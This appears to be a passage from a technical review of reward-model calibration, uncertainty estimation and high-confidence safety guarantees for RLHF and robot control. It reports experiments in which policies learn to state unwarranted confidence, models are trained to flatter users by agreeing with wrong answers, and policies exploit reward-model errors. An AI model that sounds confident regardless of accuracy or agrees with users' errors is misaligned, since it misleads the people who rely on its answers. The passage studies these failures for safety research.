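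The difference between two expected ratings isn't a Bradley–Terry score difference, so it has to be rescaled before the Bradley–Terry formula can convert it to a probability. When the margin between two responses was above 0.2, WildReward picked the right one 87% of the time, but the formula gives 87% only at a margin of 1.9. To convert the margins, Peng and colleagues fitted Platt scaling on half of RM-Bench Normal, a benchmark of response pairs with one correct choice, and tested it on the other half. WildReward's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, against 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

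This result shows that WildReward's margins can be turned into calibrated probabilities when labels from the same benchmark are available. It doesn't show that the raw scores are calibrated or that the fitted a and b would work on other prompts. A model can also have a low ECE without useful margins, like the earlier one that predicted 69% for every pair. WildReward's margins do carry information, because it was less accurate on pairs with small margins. About half of the test pairs had margins above 0.2, and overall accuracy was 77% to 78%, so it must have been right on only about 67% to 70% of the rest.

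User ratings can also reward unsafe behaviour, because people complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such ratings, about 0.3% of the data. In test pairs where refusing was right, the smaller of their two models chose the refusal 90% of the time with these corrections and 29% without them. A model perfectly calibrated to the uncorrected ratings would have accurately predicted users' annoyance, and a policy trained on its predictions would have learned to refuse less.

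### Disagreement among people and lack of data

Suppose two reward models fit the available data equally well. For one pair of outputs, the first model predicts a 90% preference for A and the second predicts 10%. For another pair, both predict 50%. The average prediction is 50% in each case, but more labels would help only with the first pair, where the data don't yet show what people prefer. On the second pair people are simply split. The variance of a single vote separates the two:

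p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p,

where p is one model's prediction and p̄ is the average over the models. For the first pair this is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and for the second it is 0.25 = 0.25 + 0. The first term on the right reflects disagreement among people, and the second reflects lack of data.

One way to estimate the second term is to train an ensemble of networks on the same labels and compare their predictions. These networks represent different estimates of the same preferences, whereas the members of Halpern and colleagues' ensemble represent differences between people. Bayesian methods instead keep a probability distribution over a network's parameters and update it as labels arrive.

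Zhou and Biyik use such a distribution to choose which comparisons to show a rater. They look for the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. In the example, the gain is 0.53 bits for the first pair and zero for the second, so the system shows the rater the first pair.

Tracking a full distribution over all of a network's parameters is expensive. Their method, PreferenceEKF, first trains the network on eight labelled pairs and records how its parameters change over 420 steps. It then finds the 200 main directions of change and writes the parameters as

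θ = A · z + θ*,

where θ* is the end point of this first training, A holds the 200 directions, and z is a list of 200 numbers. The method keeps a normal distribution over z. After each new answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking uncertain quantities, moves the centre of the distribution in proportion to the gap between the answer and the prediction. It moves further when the current estimate is uncertain. The filter also needs an assumed level of label noise. If engineers set this too low, the network fits the first few answers too closely and then predicts new ones less well.

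Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with an ensemble after 60 chosen comparisons. With five networks each, PreferenceEKF typically assigned a probability of 80% to the observed preference and the ensemble assigned 60%, as calculated from their average log-likelihoods. With 100 networks each, the probabilities were 77% and 73%, so much of the ensemble's disadvantage came from having few members. Larger ensembles are also slower, and in the main experiments PreferenceEKF was already about five times as fast as an ensemble of five. The tests with five and 100 networks used only three random seeds. As described earlier, PreferenceEKF had the lower ECE but the ensemble had the lower Brier score.

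Choosing questions by information gain clearly helped the ensemble (p < 0.001), but PreferenceEKF did almost as well with random questions (p = 0.077). A better estimate of uncertainty didn't make the choice of questions more valuable in this case.

### Scores for rarely compared runs

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, address the problem that some recorded runs appear in many comparisons and others in very few. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training doesn't account for this. If a run wins its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as its score rises, just as it would if the run had won a thousand comparisons.

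Their method, UA-PbRL, keeps such scores moderate by adding imaginary wins and losses against an average run. In the simplest case, where a run has w wins and l losses and all its opponents are average, its score becomes

r = log((α + w) / (β + l)),

with α imaginary wins and β imaginary losses. If both are 1, a single win gives a score of 0.69, or a 67% chance of beating an average run. A hundred wins give a score of 4.6, or 99%. In the full method, a network estimates α and β for each run from the comparisons. The same comparisons then enter the formula again as w and l, so they count twice, which could make the scores more extreme than the evidence justifies.

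UA-PbRL then trains a reward model that outputs an average and a spread for each step, and a policy that maximises the average of its worst outcomes. Xu and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, Ant and Swimmer, which had to reach a destination. A region on the way made their movements erratic. The table gives the average number of time steps spent in that region, and the average reward over all runs and over the worst tenth.

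| Method | Ant: risky steps | Ant: reward, all / worst tenth | Swimmer: risky steps | Swimmer: reward, all / worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 58 | −1,815 / −3,092 | 333 | −2,822 / −4,513 |
| Ensemble of five, cautious policy | 51 | −1,677 / −2,592 | 220 | −2,791 / −3,792 |
| UA-PbRL with α = β = 1 | 44 | −2,061 / −2,577 | 252 | −2,711 / −3,856 |
| UA-PbRL without caution | 53 | −1,768 / −2,635 | 231 | −2,575 / −4,070 |
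| UA-PbRL | 22 | −1,896 / −2,215 | 114 | −2,913 / −3,498 |

The full method spent the least time in the risky region and had the best worst-case rewards, though its average reward was slightly lower. Removing either the learned α and β or the cautious policy roughly doubled the time in that region.

But in this experiment, the dangerous region was also the one with less data. Erratic movements produced many different runs through it, so each run appeared in fewer comparisons. The program that generated the preferences also took risky steps into account. Uncertainty would not flag a hazard that appeared in thousands of comparisons, and it would make a safe but unfamiliar route look risky.

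Xu and colleagues argue that harmful responses are likewise rare in the data for language models, and so have high uncertainty. They fine-tuned two models on safety comparisons, tested them on 280 prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, and reported that UA-PbRL reduced harmful outputs. That reduction depends on harmful responses staying rare in the data. The test compared safety and quality, not whether the reward model's probabilities were right, so it isn't evidence of calibration.

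### Why members of an ensemble share errors

The five networks in Zhou and Biyik's ensemble had the same design and labels, and differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. If one network learns to reward length, the others probably will too, and they will all agree on too high a reward for a long, wrong answer.

Suppose each member's error has variance v, and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ. The average of M members then has an error variance of

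ρv + (1 − ρ)v / M.

With v = 1, ρ = 0.8 and five members, this is 0.84. With 100 members it falls only to 0.80, because averaging removes only the part of the error that members don't share. The spread among members also reflects only this unshared part, which has a variance of 0.2. Estimating the typical error from the spread would therefore give 0.45, when it is actually about 0.9.

Bayesian methods have a similar weakness. PreferenceEKF varies one trained network along only 200 directions, and a mistake in the labels affects every resulting network. Xu and colleagues also object that nobody has explained how the spread among an ensemble's members relates to uncertainty in human preferences. More varied training data or different base models should lower ρ, but they can't correct a mistake that all the raters make.

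### Reward models that favour confident wording

Confidence can also be part of the text that a reward model scores. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to responses from RewardBench. They gave one copy of each response a random confidence from 7 to 10 and another copy one from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the response. Adding high confidence to rejected responses and low confidence to preferred ones also made the models score the rejected response above the preferred one much more often.

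Even a calibrated reward model can have this bias. If 80% of raters prefer the more confidently worded version of an answer, a calibrated Bradley–Terry model has to score it 1.4 points higher. Training then teaches the policy to sound confident, whether or not it is right. One model can be perfectly calibrated while the other is poorly calibrated, because the reward model's confidence is compared with people's choices and the policy's with how often its answers are correct.

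Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, continues training the reward model on high- and low-confidence copies of each response. With c for the preferred response and d for the rejected one, its loss is

−log σ(r(c, high) − r(c, low)) − log σ(r(d, low) − r(d, high)).

The reward model learns to favour confidence in preferred responses and doubt in rejected ones. This does not require knowing which answers are correct, but it uses preference as a proxy for correctness. If raters rejected a correct answer because it was badly written, the model learns to favour doubt about it.

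PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward during training. It removes the stated confidence from a response, scores the rest, and computes

reward = r + 2 · (r − r̄) · (s − 0.5),

where r̄ is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose r̄ is 1. A response that scores 3 gets a reward of 4.6 if it states 90% confidence and 1.8 if it states 20%. For a response that scores −1, the rewards are −2.6 and 0.2.

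PPO-C penalises misplaced confidence, but it doesn't reward accurate probabilities. The reward is linear in the stated confidence, s, so the policy does best by stating 100% confidence when its expected score is above average and 0% when it is below. With a penalty based on the Brier score, the policy would instead do best by stating the true probability of being correct.

The table shows the ECE of the policy's stated confidence for Llama3-8B when it answers without writing out its reasoning.

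| Test | Before PPO | PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Both methods lowered the ECE on every test, and accuracy stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of ordinary PPO. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, were also similar, at 8.00 for PPO, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C.

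However, the policies remained very overconfident on hard questions. On GSM8K, the PPO-C policy got 10% of the answers right, and its ECE implies an average stated confidence of about 90%. Its confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right. Across the six tests, a randomly chosen correct answer had a 49% to 59% chance of carrying more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better overall level of confidence.

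The results also complicate the claim that training on human preferences makes policies overconfident. In this setting, ordinary PPO lowered the ECE on four of the six tests. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, which by itself narrows the gap between high confidence and accuracy.

### Confidence after training for agreement

A policy also has an unstated confidence, which is the probability it gives each answer. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, damages the calibration of this confidence. The experiment trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward of +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging. Confident wording earned up to 0.5 more.

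On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the original model and 0.103 after sycophancy training. Despite the paper's title, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). A third model, fine-tuned on correct answers, had an ECE of 0.099. The test questions contained no planted answers, so a model could have learned to flatter users and still kept accurate probabilities on them. The training may also have been too weak. Before it began, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled conversations.

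Sahoo then applied matrix scaling, which replaces the probabilities p of the four options with

softmax(W · log p + b),

where softmax turns any list of numbers into probabilities, W is a 4 × 4 matrix and b is a list of four numbers. If W only divides every entry by T and b is zero, this is temperature scaling. But a general W mixes the options, so matrix scaling can change which option comes first, and here it raised accuracy by 1.5 to 3 percentage points. It has 20 parameters, which Sahoo fitted on 200 questions and tested on the other 800.

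After scaling, the ECE was 0.042 for the sycophantic model, 0.037 for the model trained on correct answers and 0.060 for the original. Sahoo interprets the difference between 0.042 and 0.037 as damage that scaling can't repair. But the original model had no sycophancy training and still ended with the highest error of the three, which contradicts this interpretation.

### Effects on the trained policy

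Better calibration often comes with better ranking, so an improved policy doesn't show which one helped. Peng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on the scores of different reward models. Its average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 with WildReward and to 60.4 with ArmoRM. The training used only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight responses to each prompt, and calibrating the scores would not have changed which two were selected. WildReward's lower ECE therefore can't explain its advantage.

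Kaufmann and colleagues trained policies for three simulated robots and a highway task on rewards from ResponseRank. These policies generally performed better than those trained on Bradley–Terry rewards, but with five runs each, the differences were often within the margin of error.

As described earlier, Zhou and Biyik's five methods led to policies of similar quality. Imitation of expert recordings may be one reason. Another may be that they averaged the rewards of all the sampled networks before training the policy. The average doesn't show where the networks disagreed, so a better estimate of uncertainty couldn't make the policy more cautious.

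*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* reports that its method improves calibration, reduces the exploitation of reward errors and produces better outputs on three preference datasets. These results are consistent with better calibration causing the other two improvements, but they don't establish this, because all three improved together.

The most direct evidence comes from the maths experiment of Agnihotri and Kapoor, whose calibrated judge had about half the ECE of a standard judge built on the same language model. Its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, and longer answers did not get higher rewards. It was also slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 95.6% of the time, against 94.3% for the standard judge. Yet they report that the improvement in the reward only partly carried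 over to the policy, because neither judge gave a usable signal for some groups of answers. For example, when every answer to a problem is wrong, a perfect judge gives them all the same score, so a method that compares them can't learn anything from that group.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) compares a fixed reward predictor with one that researchers repeatedly updated on real outcomes. At training step 96, the fixed predictor overestimated the real reward by about 2.0 and the updated one by 0.85. After another update with 236 real runs, the updated predictor's gap fell to 0.17 at step 128. The paper calls these updates calibration, but they retrain the predictor on new data, so the result supports collecting new outcomes rather than rescaling old scores. The outcomes were measurable results rather than human preferences.

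An experiment could isolate the effect of calibration by changing the gaps between scores but not their order. For example, engineers could take a reward model that is overconfident only about medical questions, fit a separate temperature for those questions, and train one policy with the correction and one without. Both reward models would rank every set of answers identically, so any systematic difference between the policies would come from calibration. The experiment would need a training algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt, because that would cancel the correction. The same design would work for a cost model, with the share of harmful answers as the measured outcome.

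## High-confidence guarantees for learned constraints

A calibrated model is right on average, but engineers deciding whether to release a policy often want to limit how often they make a dangerous mistake. For example, they might want a procedure that releases an unsafe policy at most 10% of the time. A high-confidence guarantee is a proof that a procedure fails with probability at most δ, which the engineers choose in advance.

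Calibration and safety guarantees can each hold without the other. Suppose 30 of 100 trained policies exceed the safety limit. A model that assigns each policy a 30% chance of exceeding it is perfectly calibrated, but if engineers release every policy with a stated risk below 50%, they release all 100, including the 30 unsafe ones. A second model assigns each policy a 90% chance, so it is badly calibrated. If engineers release only policies with a stated risk below 10%, they release none, and therefore no unsafe ones.

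If a model were perfectly calibrated, engineers could base a guarantee on it by releasing only policies with a stated risk of at most 10%. But a finite test can show only that a model is approximately calibrated, and only for policies like those tested. Methods that offer guarantees therefore add a margin, which shrinks as the evidence grows.

### Learning a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers a constraint from experts' behaviour. It usually treats the reward as known and assumes the experts earn as much reward as they can without breaking the constraint. For example, if drivers never take a shortcut that would save time, the shortcut is probably forbidden.

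Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to turn this into a calculation. Leaving out a constant that scales the reward, the probability that an expert produces a given run is

P(run) = e^(reward) · φ(run) / Z,

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that states how acceptable the run is, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training looks for the φ that makes the demonstrations most likely. It alternates between two steps. The first trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, and the second adjusts the constraint by comparing the policy's runs with the experts'.

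Suppose three routes have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. If all three are allowed, experts should take the first route 67% of the time. Two demonstrations that avoid it are weak evidence of a constraint, because both would avoid it by chance 11% of the time. With 20 demonstrations, the chance is about one in three billion.

Demonstrations provide much less evidence about unattractive options. Experts would almost never take a route with a reward of −5 even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations doesn't show whether it is forbidden. This matters if engineers later combine the learned constraint with a different reward.

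### Choosing a confidence level

Earlier ICRL methods return a single best estimate of the constraint, or the average of many plausible constraints. Either can be looser than the true constraint, and these methods don't report how likely that is. Subramanian and colleagues' method, CA-ICRL, lets engineers choose a confidence level λ, such as 90%, and is designed to produce a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability. For example, if the true minimum distance between cars is 20 metres, a learned minimum of 23 metres is strict enough, but one of 18 metres is not.

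The method interprets φ as the share of people who would judge a run safe. It describes the uncertainty about this share with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters that work like counts of safe and unsafe examples. Instead of the average of this distribution, the method uses a lower value φ* for which

P(φ ≥ φ*) ≥ λ.

To see the effect, suppose a new run closely resembles n demonstrations, all of them safe, and we start with no opinion about φ.

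| Similar demonstrations | Average of φ | φ* at 70% confidence | φ* at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 55% | 32% |
| 9 | 91% | 89% | 79% |
| 99 | 99% | 99% | 98% |

With one similar demonstration, the method treats the run as much riskier than the best estimate suggests. With 99, the difference nearly disappears. More demonstrations therefore loosen the constraint at a given confidence level, and a higher confidence level tightens it. The table also shows that a high-confidence constraint is usually miscalibrated, because it uses a lower bound on a probability, which is below the best estimate by design.

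In the actual method, a neural network compares the new run with every demonstration and sets how much each one adds to the two counts. Training adjusts this network to make the demonstrations likely. Each demonstration can add at most 1 to each count. Without this cap, the network could output counts of any size and raise φ* back to any value below 1 at any confidence level, so the engineers' choice of λ would make no difference. Because the network learns the counts, φ* isn't automatically a valid lower bound, and Subramanian and colleagues support the confidence level with experiments rather than a proof.

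Engineers can also use the method to check whether they have enough demonstrations. They specify a confidence level and a minimum reward. If there are few demonstrations, the constraint is very strict, and a policy that obeys it earns little reward. If the reward is below the minimum, the method reports that there are too few demonstrations, and the engineers collect more and run it again.

However, low reward can have other causes. If the true constraint rules out the required reward, no number of demonstrations will be enough. Policy training can also fail. A "no" answer therefore means that the engineers have not yet reached their target, and more data may not help.

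### Evidence for the confidence-aware method

Subramanian and colleagues tested CA-ICRL on five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. The robots had to stay within a range of positions. The car had to keep at least 20 metres from other cars in one highway task and drive at no more than 40 metres per second in the other. The expert data for the robots came from a policy trained with the true constraint, and the researchers kept only runs that satisfied it. The highway data came from recordings of human drivers.

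At a confidence level of 70%, fewer than 30% of runs broke the true constraint for four of the five robots. The exception was Biased Pendulum, where a cart earns more reward for moving in the forbidden direction and every method did poorly. In 50 repetitions, CA-ICRL generally broke the constraint less often and earned more reward than four other methods. Most of the differences were statistically significant, with exceptions on Biased Pendulum.

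Changing the method's settings also had the intended effects. On a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. With the confidence level fixed at 80%, reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 300, and the violation rate was below 20% each time. Reaching a higher minimum reward took more demonstrations.

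The violation rates are only indirect evidence for the confidence level, which is the probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. Suppose the true speed limit is 40 and the learned limit is always 41. The learned limit is never strict enough, so the true confidence is 0%. But if the car exceeds 40 in only a fifth of its runs, the violation rate is 20%, which looks consistent with 80% confidence. A direct test would learn the constraint from many separate sets of demonstrations and count how often it was strict enough.

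Subramanian and colleagues also measured the expected calibration error of the learned constraint, on 250 runs that satisfied the true constraint and 250 that broke it. On four of the five robots, CA-ICRL had a lower error than VICRL, an earlier method that also learns a distribution over constraints. This supports CA-ICRL's estimates, but it isn't evidence for the confidence level either, because a calibrated model can still be too lenient half the time.

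The method can't guarantee that a policy will never break the true constraint. It also assumes that experts don't make mistakes, so if some drivers in the data tailgate, more demonstrations will increase the method's confidence that tailgating is safe.

### How HC-RLHF trains and tests a policy

HC-RLHF, the method that Chittepu and colleagues developed for language models, does come with a proof. It starts from a reward model and a cost model trained on comparisons, then follows four steps:

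1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train a policy on the training set under a stricter limit than the real one.
3. Let the policy answer the test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute an upper bound on the average cost.
4. Release the policy if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The third step uses a standard statistical bound, Student's t. If m test responses have an average cost of C̄ and a standard deviation of s, the bound is

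U = C̄ + t · s / √m,

where t depends on δ and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. With 4,000 responses and a standard deviation of 10, the second term is 0.2. For a limit of 0, a policy with an average of −0.5 passes, because its bound is −0.3. A policy with an average of −0.1 fails, although it is more likely safe than not.

The procedure can release an unsafe policy only if the true average of the learned cost is above the limit while the upper bound is below it. The upper bound is then below the true average, which happens with probability at most δ. The test responses must not have influenced training, because the policy could otherwise look safe only on those prompts.

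A policy trained to sit exactly at the limit would usually fail this test. The second step therefore requires

C̄ + K · s ≤ τ,

where τ is the limit. K is a sum of two terms, one for the size of the training batch and one for the size of the test set, which the researchers multiply by 4 and 2. If a batch holds 128 responses and the test set 4,000, K is about 0.5. With a standard deviation of 10, training then pushes the average cost down to about −5 for a limit of 0, although the test requires only −0.2.

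This large margin also gives some protection against safety compensation. The earlier pair of responses, with costs of −10 and 5, meets a limit of 0 on average. But their standard deviation is 7.5, so with K = 0.5 the left side of the training condition is 1.25, and the policy violates the condition. The protection is partial, because costs of −15 and 5 would just satisfy the condition, and the final test doesn't include this margin.

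### What the trials can establish

Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the language model Qwen2-1.5B, with an average cost limit of 0, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts resampled from a larger set. They checked each released policy on a large set of other prompts. None of the 30 runs released a policy with an average cost above the limit.

If the true failure rate were 10%, the probability of 30 runs without a failure would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The trials are therefore just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in this setting is below 10% (more exactly, below 9.5%). Showing that it is below 1% would take 299 runs without a failure.

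However, the trials provide little evidence about how well the test works. All 30 policies passed it, so the procedure never returned "no solution found", and the cautious training alone would have produced the same result. To evaluate the test, researchers would need to count how many candidates pass when their true average is slightly above the limit. All the runs also used the same cost model, so they don't show how much the results would vary with another.

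A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 test prompts and one run for each limit.

| Limit on average cost | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| HC-RLHF meets it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

One would expect this pattern, because nothing in Safe RLHF's training favors ending below the limit once the limit becomes hard to reach. But a difference of two failures in five runs could easily be chance (p = 0.44), and Chittepu and colleagues note that a single trial can't establish a failure rate. A fairer comparison would also give Safe RLHF a stricter training limit, to separate the effect of the margin from that of the rest of the method.

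The extra caution didn't make the policies less helpful. On 100 prompts, a GPT-4o mini judge rated HC-RLHF's version of Llama3.2-3B more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, with 15 ties. The judge also rated HC-RLHF's version more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29. The results for Qwen2.5-3B were similar. The differences in helpfulness are unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences in harmlessness are less certain (p = 0.06 and 0.10 in a sign test that ignores ties).

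A 10% failure rate is measured over all training runs, including those that release no policy, so more than 10% of released policies can be unsafe. Suppose 100 runs produce 95 unsafe policies and 5 safe ones. If a tenth of the unsafe policies and all the safe ones pass the test, about two thirds of the released policies are unsafe. The guarantee still holds, because fewer than 10 of the 100 runs released an unsafe policy.

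Repeated attempts are risky for the same reason. If engineers change the settings after each failure and try again, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe candidates passes can be as high as 65%, even with new test data each time. Engineers who plan ten attempts can restore the original guarantee by using δ = 0.01 for each.

### From learned cost to actual harm

The theorem limits the chance of releasing a policy whose average learned cost is too high. To conclude anything about actual harm, engineers have to assume that a low learned cost means little harm. This assumption fails for the delivery robot described earlier. Given enough test trips, the robot would pass a test against the limit of 12 at a speed just below 6, although its true cost is almost 18. More trips would only make the engineers more certain of the learned cost. In the 30 trials, the researchers used the same cost model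 to decide whether a released policy was safe, so this kind of error could not show up as a failure.

The cost model's zero point makes the problem worse. Chittepu and colleagues trained the model on comparisons alone and deliberately left out the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to anchor zero. Comparison training raises one cost in each pair and lowers the other by the same amount, so zero probably ends up near the cost of the average response in the comparison data. If so, a limit of 0 means roughly "no more harmful than the average response that raters compared", which is a weak standard if many of those responses were harmful. This also makes it hard to interpret the finding that at least 97% of HC-RLHF's responses had costs on the safe side of zero. Engineers could fix this by restoring the safety labels, and the proof would still apply.

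The guarantee also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test set. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that this can fail, because harmful requests may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. If 1% of test prompts are attempts to obtain dangerous instructions and the policy handles them badly, those failures barely affect the average. After someone publishes a successful method, such attempts might make up 20% of prompts, and the guarantee doesn't cover that change.

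Student's t is exact only if the average of the test costs follows a normal distribution. With thousands of responses, the approximation is usually good, but it fails when harm is very rare and very large. Suppose each of a robot's trips costs 11, except for one in 10,000 that ends in an accident and costs 20,000. The true average is 13, above a limit of 12. A sample of 4,000 trips has a 67% chance of missing every accident. All the costs in such a sample are 11, so the test approves this unsafe robot 67% of the time instead of the intended maximum of 10%.

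Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. It requires only that costs lie between known values a and b, and replaces the margin with

(b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

For language-model costs between −20 and 20, this adds a modest 0.68 with 4,000 responses, compared with 0.2 for Student's t at a standard deviation of 10. For the robot it adds about 340, so no policy could pass. Rejecting every policy is correct here, since 4,000 trips can't rule out an accident that happens once in 10,000.

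### A test on fresh human labels

Engineers can avoid the assumption about the cost model by asking people to label a sample of the final policy's responses as safe or unsafe, then computing an upper bound on the share that are unsafe. If raters find no unsafe responses in a sample of 1,000, the share is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If they find 10, it is below 1.7% with the same confidence.

Such a test doesn't depend on the cost model's zero point or on the size of its scores, and it covers the outputs that training selected. The cost model can still guide training, but its errors can no longer cause the engineers to approve an unsafe policy and only make a candidate more likely to fail. To include severity, raters could score each response from 0 to 10. With 1,000 responses and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.34 points to the average.

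Fresh labels don't remove the assumption about prompts, and they can't reveal dangers that most raters overlook. They are also valid for only one policy, so any further training requires a new test.

### Conformal prediction and conformal risk control

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold for a trained model. They work with any score, even a badly calibrated one.

Suppose people have stopped a robot nine times because it was behaving unsafely, and engineers set an alarm to sound whenever the learned cost reaches the lowest value it had at those nine moments. If the next unsafe moment is like the earlier ones, its cost is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. It therefore has a one in ten chance of being the lowest, in which case the alarm misses it. This calculation uses only the order of the costs, so the chance of a miss is the same even if the cost model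 is poor, but the threshold will then be low and the alarm will often sound when nothing is wrong.

This argument assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the ten moments is equally likely. The assumption holds for independent samples from the same source, but fails if the robot moves to a new city or engineers retrain the policy after setting the threshold.

Conformal risk control extends the idea from misses to any loss between 0 and some maximum B. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, summarise the rule. With n labelled examples, engineers choose the least cautious threshold at which

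(n / (n + 1)) · average loss + B / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the highest acceptable expected loss. The second term treats the next case as if it were the worst possible. The loss must never increase as the threshold becomes more cautious.

Suppose a delivery robot hands control to a human operator when the learned cost of a planned trip is above a threshold. The engineers have 99 recorded trips with human safety labels. A trip has a loss of 1 if the robot would have continued alone and people labelled the trip unsafe, and 0 otherwise. The engineers want an expected loss of at most 5%.

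| Hand over above a cost of | Unsafe trips continued | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 6 | 7% |
| 1 | 4 | 5% |
| 0 | 1 | 2% |

The rule selects a threshold of 1. The observed rate there is 4 out of 99, or 4.04%, and the extra term raises it to 5%.

This guarantee limits only the average rate over all the sets of 99 trips that the engineers might have collected, so the true rate for the set they did collect can exceed 5%. If they could place the threshold anywhere and set it as high as the rule allows, the true rate would exceed 5% in about 44% of sets. A high-confidence guarantee would require a stricter rule, such as allowing one unsafe trip instead of four, which reduces that chance to about 4%.

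The source of the labels matters as much in Overman and Bayati's method as in HC-RLHF. Their method uses conformal risk control to decide when a helpful language model should act alone and when a more cautious "guardian" model should choose among the helpful model's preferred answers. They calculate the loss from the guardian's scores, so the guarantee limits how far the chosen answer scores below the one the guardian rates highest. It doesn't cover kinds of harm that the guardian's scores fail to reflect.

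### An alarm learned from human stops

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal prediction to a constraint that comes directly from people. A person watches recordings of a robot and stops each one when the robot first acts unsafely. The method stores the robot's state at each stop and later sounds an alarm whenever the robot comes within a distance r of a stored state.

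To set r, the method measures the distance from each stored state to its nearest neighbour among the others, and sorts these distances. With N stops and an acceptable miss rate of ε, r is the k-th smallest distance, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

For 25 stops and a miss rate of 20%, k is 21. The method uses the same stops to define the unsafe region and to calibrate it, which helps when failures are rare. Feldman and colleagues prove that this reuse is valid. But with 25 stops, the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 3.8%. In practice, the method also subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, which reduces false alarms without affecting the guarantee.

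The first test used a simulated quadcopter that flew towards a goal with no information about four obstacles. It crashed in 52% of runs. The simulator labelled these crashes automatically, and the researchers built the alarm from 25 of them. If 52% of runs would crash and the alarm misses at most 20% of those, at most 10.4% of runs should crash without a warning. There were no crashes in 50 new runs that stopped at the first alarm. The miss rate can be lower than ε because the proof covers only the moment of the crash, while the alarm can also sound earlier in the run.

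In the second test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 of them. The alarm used camera images, and its average miss rate across 20 random splits of the data stayed below the chosen ε with every method of processing the images. All the labels came from one person, so the guarantee covers only what that person considers unsafe. When several labellers disagree, Feldman and colleagues suggest building a region for each labeller and sounding the alarm whenever the system enters any of them.

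The guarantee no longer holds if the policy changes. When Feldman and colleagues made the quadcopter treat the learned region as an obstacle, it still crashed in 32% of 50 runs, mostly near the corners of the real obstacles. A policy that never enters the region can only make errors outside it, so the alarm would miss all of them, whatever the value of ε. They got better results by keeping the original policy and switching to a backup, which steered towards earlier safe flights, when the planned path entered the region. With ε = 0.1, the crash rate fell to 14% in the same kind of test. This is still above the 5.2% expected from the alarm's miss rate, although they report rates close to that level over larger sets of runs. The approach also made a real quadcopter safer in a series of 30 flights.

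Feldman and colleagues also calculate how quickly the guarantee weakens when the kinds of error change. If d is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the miss rate can rise to

ε + (N / (N + 1)) · (2d − d²).

With 25 stops and ε = 5%, a distance of 0.1 raises the limit from 5% to 23%. The 23% is a worst case. In a simulation where the quadcopter could crash on either side of a room, the miss rate stayed near 5% when a quarter of the flights in the data started on one side, even if all the later flights started there. It rose sharply when none of the flights in the data started on that side.

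### Limiting the worst toxic responses

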